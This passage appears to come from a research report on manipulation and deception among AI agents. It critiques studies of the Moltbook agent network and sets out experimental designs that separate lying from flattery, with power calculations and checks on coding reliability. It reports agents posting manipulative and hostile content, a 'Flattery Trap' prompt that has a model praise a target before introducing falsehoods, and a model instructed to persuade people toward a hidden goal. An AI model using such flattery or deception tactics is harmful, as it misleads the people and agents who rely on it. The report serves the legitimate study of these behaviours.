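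However, the scores are poor evidence of what agents found persuasive. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the sample. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once, so scripts may well have produced much of the score.

Comments had a similar problem. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script. Three of the four also wrote three of the top-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list.

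A few posts could also account for much of the sixfold difference in scores. If the four top posts count as attacks, they received more than half of all the points given to attack posts. Without them, the average attack post would have scored at most about 135.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the replies to attack posts. About 4.9 per cent complied, 7.5 per cent gave warnings or reported the post, and 17 per cent discussed it as philosophy. Replies are a better measure of effect than a score, but an agent can write that it agrees and then do nothing, and some of the replies may have come from the scripted accounts.

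### How much of the content is manipulative?

Two other studies tried to measure manipulative content more broadly. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then divided the harmful ones into toxic, manipulative and malicious. It labelled 18.28 per cent of all posts harmful, including the 12.88 per cent it labelled manipulative. Zerhoudi and colleagues coded both posts and comments, and labelled 27.6 per cent of them harmful and 17.3 per cent manipulative.

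| Study | Material | How it was coded | Manipulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues** | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, to 5 February | Search for patterns of attack | About 1% (social engineering only) |
| ***When Agents Talk*** | 228,684 posts, to 13 February | Judgement by a language model | 12.88% |
| **Zerhoudi and colleagues** | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, to 9 March | Similarity to labelled examples | 17.3% |

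The first figure is so much lower mainly because Zhang and colleagues looked for attacks, while the other two studies use much broader, nearly identical descriptions of manipulation. These include showering someone with affection, appealing to fear, demanding obedience and expressing hostility to humans.

The remaining difference therefore probably comes from the material and how it was coded. Comments made up 84 per cent of what Zerhoudi and colleagues coded, and their data ran for more than three weeks longer. They also used a cruder method, in which a program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave it the label of the nearest group of examples. The examples came from 44,376 posts that two people had labelled. Every label had 20 groups, however rare it was, which could inflate the share of rare labels.

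Texts can also be similar because they share a subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 38 per cent of items about identity as manipulative, compared with 9 per cent of those about technology. Agents may use more pressure when they write about identity, but a sincere post about consciousness may also resemble a manipulative one. When experts checked about 400 labels assigned by the language model that 10a Labs used, they disagreed most often about manipulation, and the firm warns that the category may include too much.

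The two methods could flag different posts even if they gave the same rate. Running both on the same sample would show how often they agree and how much of the gap between their rates comes from differences in the material.

Neither rate measures manipulation as this report defines it. *When Agents Talk* counts a false claim to authority as manipulative, but such a claim may be only deceptive. Hostility to humans need not involve deception or manipulation. Like other ways of coding text, both methods would often miss true statements that mislead.

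The rates also don't show how many agents try to manipulate others, because a few accounts can publish a large share of the posts. On 31 January, two linked accounts published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. 10a Labs describes these posts as hostile, manipulative or deceptive. If all of them count as harmful, the two accounts wrote about 17 per cent of the harmful posts, and without them the harmful rate would fall from 18.3 to 15.6 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5 per cent of harmful posts and comments.

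### Telling agents from humans

Readers can rarely tell from a post whether the agent chose its content or the owner dictated it. The security breach also let anyone post as any agent. According to Li, researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time.

Li tried to detect human influence from posting rhythm. OpenClaw agents originally checked Moltbook at regular intervals of about four hours or more, but a person could prompt one at any time. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

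Li classed accounts by how regularly they posted, using the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Accounts below 0.5 were classed as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. An account that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.18, so it would be classed as autonomous. If the intervals were 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the mean would be the same but the coefficient would be about 1.44, and the account would be classed as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

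Li then traced six viral themes to the accounts that first posted about them. Claims of consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism all began with irregular accounts. Hostility to humans began with an account in the unclear range, but its share of posts fell to about a seventh after the shutdown, so Li attributes it to humans too. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, and the origin of talk about a secret language is uncertain. Li concludes that humans largely drove the viral posts, since none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account.

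That last result is weaker than it seems, because few accounts were classified as autonomous. Li could classify the first poster's rhythm for only four of the six themes. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time.

The method can also mistake an autonomous agent for a prompted one. An agent that wakes on schedule but decides at random to post only a quarter of the times it wakes has a coefficient of about 0.87. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, so that agents checked the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days would have a coefficient of 1.24, and Li would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed its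 schedule exactly.

Posts directed by a person can also look autonomous. For example, an owner can write a manifesto and tell an agent to post it every four hours. Regular posting shows that a program controls the timing, but a person may still have chosen the content.

Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the idea that people actively using their agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it. Li's explanation for this rise, that autonomous agents needed no manual reconnection, conflicts with the first explanation.

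A theme's decline after the shutdown doesn't show where the theme came from either. Use of "my human" fell by a factor of 3.9, more than the consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency themes, even though Li attributes the phrase to the platform. Interest in any of these themes may simply have faded.

Humans were probably still involved in the viral posts, since the database was unprotected, some accounts were scripted and owners had control over their agents. But the figure of 54.8 per cent depends too much on the method to serve as an estimate of how many agents humans were directing.

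### Exposure and effect

Suppose Alder posts a misleading recommendation of the carton supplier on Moltbook and gets 500 upvotes. Birch may have missed the post, read it and ignored it, or placed an order because of it. The public record would look the same in each case. 10a Labs says its study documents exposure to harmful content and doesn't try to measure whether agents changed their behaviour. Even exposure is uncertain, because the study counts published posts, and few agents can have read all 4,999 posts from that one minute.

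Votes can't fill this gap. Moltbook's instructions had long recommended upvoting good posts, but 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Around 1 March, the site made voting an explicit step in the agents' routine, and the share of comments with upvotes then rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. Some votes may therefore reflect the instructions more than any opinion of the author. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, but downvotes were extremely rare across the site.

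Karma doesn't seem to measure trustworthiness either. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The correlation between these ratings and karma was 0.02. The median karma was 117 for the agents with poor ratings and 116 for those with good ones. The ratings came from an outside judge, so they don't show whom the agents trusted.

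A few studies examine whether agents respond to each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared agents' new posts with their earlier successful and unsuccessful posts, and found that votes and comments had negligible influence on content. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. These findings are compatible because feedback could change how often agents post without changing what they post about. But the topic may be as much a cause of a hostile reply as the earlier post, and none of these measures shows a change in belief or trust.

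A security team got more than 1,000 agent endpoints to visit its site within a week, which is some evidence that agents act on what they encounter.

Moltbook may also give agents little chance to build trust. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1 per cent of interacting pairs replied to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to the discussions under their own posts. An agent that meets another only once can believe or reject the other's claim, but has no later chance to show whether its trust has changed.

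To measure how a post affects an agent, researchers would need a log of the posts the agent read, its answers to questions on the subject before and after reading, and a record of what it then did outside Moltbook, such as installing a program or sending money. To measure trust, they would also need to track how often the agent checked or relied on the same author's claims in later dealings. The owner's instructions and prompts would help them tell whether the agent was responding to the post or following an order.

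Moltbook's public data contain little of this, but researchers can collect much of it from agents they deploy themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), for example, describes agents with known settings. One set of rules left the agents' memory on and directed them to post and comment on their own judgement, while another directed them to start every session without any history. Such differences matter for trust because an agent that forgets Alder after each session can't learn from Alder's record.

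## How can an experiment separate the effect of deception from that of manipulation?

Researchers can separate the two effects by choosing the sender's messages themselves and varying deception and manipulation independently. In most experiments so far, both changed together. In the reputation game, for example, the flattering agent also lied in every message. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt called the "Flattery Trap", which tells a model to praise its target until the target lowers its guard and then to introduce false information. If the target accepts the false information, we can't tell whether the praise made any difference.

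### Four kinds of message

A two-by-two design uses a separate set of runs for each combination of two factors. One factor is whether the messages contain false content. The other is whether they contain an influence that bypasses the receiver's reasoning, such as praise that gives no information about the decision. Suppose a carton costs 10 euros, Alder knows this, and Birch and Cedar can pay to check any price.

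| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| **True price** | "A carton costs 10 euros. Your last forecast covered the next 12 weeks." | "A carton costs 10 euros. Your last forecast was superb, only 2 per cent out." |
| **False price** | "A carton costs 8 euros. Your last forecast covered the next 12 weeks." | "A carton costs 8 euros. Your last forecast was superb, only 2 per cent out." |

All four messages mention the forecast and are about equally long, so the columns differ only in the praise. The forecast must really have been 2 per cent out, because otherwise the praise would also be a lie and no cell would contain manipulation without deception.

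Everything else stays the same across the cells, including the model and instructions behind Birch and Cedar, the task, the cost of checking and the number of messages. The experimenter randomly assigns each run to a cell and starts it with fresh copies of the receivers. To test repetition instead of praise, the experimenter would have to send the same number of neutral messages in the other cells.

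Writing the messages in advance also avoids the risk that a model told to argue for something false will change its manner of arguing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false positions. The models with false positions made more misleading statements, but they also acknowledged the target's view more often and used less mathematics.

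Flattery was the only tactic in that study that predicted success. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the persuader used it. But persuaders flattered targets more when the targets already agreed with them, so the flattery may have been a response to agreement rather than its cause. According to the paper, establishing that flattery causes success would require random assignment.

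Buyl and colleagues came close to testing one row of the design by presenting identical arguments with and without small talk. They didn't vary whether the arguments were true, so adding a true and a false version of each would complete the design. Bhandary and colleagues followed the same logic when they switched permission to lie and the record of past truthfulness on and off separately, but an agent that is permitted to lie won't necessarily lie.

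### What a study of one strategy would miss

The figures in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumption that Alder gives a false price in 40 per cent of its messages in the two cells with lies, and never in the other cells.

| Alder's strategy (invented data) | Reputation | Honesty | Excess reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| **Lies only** | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
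| **Flattery only** | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| **Both** | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |

Lying lowers Alder's reputation by 0.20 if Alder doesn't flatter anyone, but by only 0.05 if it does. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects, here 0.15, an interaction. A researcher whose senders never used flattery would conclude that lying badly damages a reputation, while one whose senders always used it would conclude that lying does almost no harm. Comparing only "neither" with "both" would show a gain of 0.05, without revealing that lying lowers the reputation by 0.20 and adding flattery then raises it by 0.25.

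The interaction might arise because flattered receivers check fewer prices and therefore miss most of the lies. The experimenter can test this by counting the checks. If flattery doesn't reduce the number of checks, it may instead make receivers more forgiving of the lies they find.

The receivers overrate Alder only when it both lies and flatters. When it flatters without lying, every price is true, and the receivers still trust it less than it deserves. Excess reputation matters because reputation alone would make flattery without lies look like the most worrying strategy.

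The experimenter also has to record the reputations of innocent peers, because Alder's score alone doesn't show whether Cedar has identified the liar or become wary of everyone. If the score of Birch, an honest peer, also falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in the cell with lies only, Alder has lost nothing relative to Birch.

Flattery can also harm innocent peers. In the reputation game, it led two mostly honest agents to regard each other as enemies. An experiment with language-model agents should measure these reputations from behaviour, such as whose prices Cedar pays to check, because the trust agents say they have poorly predicts what they do.

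### One society is one observation

If Birch catches Alder lying and tells Cedar, both think less of Alder, but only Birch discovered the lie. In a society of ten receivers, one early discovery could determine all ten opinions. The experimenter should therefore average the receivers' opinions within each run and count the run as one observation.

Counting every agent separately is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation, where a million data packets from one run count as one experimental unit observed a million times.

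Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) looked for such dependence in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Groups of eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, discussed a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussion, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In one of two scenarios, the answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points across five personality traits, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same briefing but no discussion.

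However, copies that generated the same number of texts without a partner shifted by 1.45 points, which wasn't significantly less than the shift after a discussion. Most of the shift may therefore come from producing text rather than from other agents. This is another reason to send neutral messages in the control cell instead of no messages.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation between agents within a run, because a shift in the average doesn't show whether agents in the same group resemble each other. The correlation ranged from about −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, treating the eight agents as independent overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.91, so they provide about as much information as four independent agents. The dependence would probably be stronger in a reputation experiment, where all the receivers judge the same sender and share their opinions of it.

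### How many runs?

Let σ be the standard deviation of the results between runs in the same cell, and *d* the difference the experimenter wants to detect between two cells. The number of runs needed in each cell is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If σ is 0.25 and *d* is 0.10, the experiment needs about 98 runs per cell.

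An interaction is the difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the random variation of four averages instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and detecting an interaction of 0.10 takes about 196 runs per cell, or 784 in total. The interaction of 0.15 in the invented data would take only about 87 per cell. But showing that lying lowers trust in a flatterer by 0.05 would take about 392 runs in each of the two cells being compared.

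The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption, which a researcher would replace with an estimate from a pilot study. A value that high is realistic. In the reputation game, the most honest agent usually ended up with a reputation near 0.93 or near 0.33, and an even split between those two values would have a standard deviation of 0.30.

Many studies of agent societies use far fewer runs. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation between agents that have to survive, uses five per setting and lists this among its limitations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and uses 30 for its own simulated forum. The next table uses the formula to show the smallest difference between two cells that we could detect with 80 per cent power, again assuming that σ is 0.25.

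| Runs per cell | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| **5** | 0.44 |
| **30** | 0.18 |
| **100** | 0.10 |
| **200** | 0.07 |

The formula underestimates for very small samples, so the true figure for five runs is higher. With three runs in each of two cells, some tests can't give a significant result. Zheng and colleagues use an exact permutation test, which counts the ways of dividing the runs into two groups that would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run in one cell scores higher than every run in the other, two of the 20 produce a difference that large, so the *p*-value is at least 0.10.

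More runs of one model only make the result for that model more precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that if researchers average 20 runs for each model and then compare models, each model counts as one observation. An experiment with 784 runs of a single model therefore can't establish how language-model agents in general respond to flattery.

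### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

An agent may often try to manipulate others but seldom succeed. In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured the frequency of manipulative behaviour ("propensity") separately from its effect on the target ("efficacy"). The targets were people rather than agents.

The study consists of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About two thirds discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The others read cards with one-sided arguments.

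In half of the conversations, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had only its goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A second language model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent under the other instructions.

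To measure efficacy, Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people changed their beliefs and whether they acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The next table shows the share of people who changed sides, among those who initially disagreed with the side that the model or the cards supported. The shares are calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
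|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Finance** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Health** | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative responses, but only 3 per cent more of the people changed sides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No other outcome on public policy changed significantly either. The instructions had a clear effect on health topics, and in finance they made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held (49 per cent compared with 42). Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy, so a low rate of manipulative messages doesn't guarantee a small effect.

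Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it spoke badly of others or cast doubt on outside information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues doesn't separate deception from manipulation. They define deception as a special case of manipulation, so they had no reason to vary the two independently. Only one set of instructions forbade the model to deceive, and some of the eight techniques, such as false promises, are deceptive. People may also have changed sides because the model gave them good arguments.

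The sample size isn't comparable with that of an agent society. Each participant counts as one observation because they talked only to the model and not to each other. We also can't assume that purchasing agents would respond to guilt, fear or urgency as these people did.

### Checking that the messages worked as intended

Even when instructed to manipulate, Gemini used none of the eight techniques in about 70 per cent of its responses. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the instructions, and the techniques themselves could have a larger effect. If the conversations were sorted by what the model wrote, the groups would no longer be random, which would raise the same doubt as the correlation between flattery and success. It is safer to compare the cells as assigned and report how many messages in each had the intended property.

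Researchers can also write and check the messages before the experiment starts. But a prepared message can't respond to what the receiver says, so the flattery may be less effective than in a real conversation.

A coder who knows the correct price can easily check for false content, but recognising manipulation is much harder. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge matched expert labels in 94.8 per cent of clear cases. It matched human coders in only 57.3 per cent of difficult cases, which were drawn from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

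Experts also labelled a few of the difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than ordinary people have, but 0.15 is still very low.

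Neither set of cases shows how reliable the judge is on ordinary messages, because one set was unusually clear and the other unusually hard. To measure that, coders would have to label a random sample from every cell without knowing which cell each message came from. The judge's errors matter most where manipulation is rare. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless responses as manipulative, these errors could account for about half of a measured rate of 8.8 per cent, but only a small part of one of 30.3 per cent.

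Coders can also distort the comparison between lying and flattery if they recognise one more reliably than the other. Suppose researchers let Alder write its own messages and have coders sort them afterwards. If the coders identify lies correctly but often misjudge flattery, the flattery group will contain some harmless messages and the control group will contain some flattery. The measured effect of flattery will then usually be too small, and lying may look more powerful only because it is easier to recognise.

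If a language model writes the messages, the experimenter also has to know what the model believes, since a false price may be a mistake. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 deception benchmarks and recommend checking that a model can give the correct answer before treating a false one as dishonest. They also recommend varying whether deception serves the model's interests, which here would mean removing Alder's discount in some runs.

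The experimenter should also check what the receivers believe, because a lie deceives only those who believe it. After each message, the experimenter could ask a copy of Birch what a carton costs and then discard the copy, so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the run. Zheng and colleagues took a similar precaution when they asked agents about their beliefs every five rounds without adding the questions to the agents' memory. In the cell with flattery only, the experimenter should also ask a copy of Birch how accurate Alder's prices are. If praise leads Birch to overestimate their accuracy, this cell contains deception too.

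Existing benchmarks offer little ready-made material for these experiments. None of the 50 that Shi and colleagues reviewed focuses mainly on misleading truths. Omissions are difficult to test because the designer has to specify what the sender should have said. For misleading truths, the designer has to work out what a receiver would infer.

Shi and colleagues suggest parallel versions of factual tests, one checking whether the model reports all the relevant facts and the other whether its framing misleads. In the packaging experiment, the row with false prices could have a counterpart in which Alder sends only the dates of the six on-time deliveries. The comparison row would then need six dates fairly selected from all ten deliveries, to keep the number of facts the same.

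Of the benchmarks, 76 per cent test whether a model deceives its users, and the others mainly test whether it deceives evaluators or developers. The review has no separate category for deceiving other agents, although some of the benchmarks use games between agents. A test built for users may not transfer to agents, because a message that misleads a person may have no effect on a program that checks every price.
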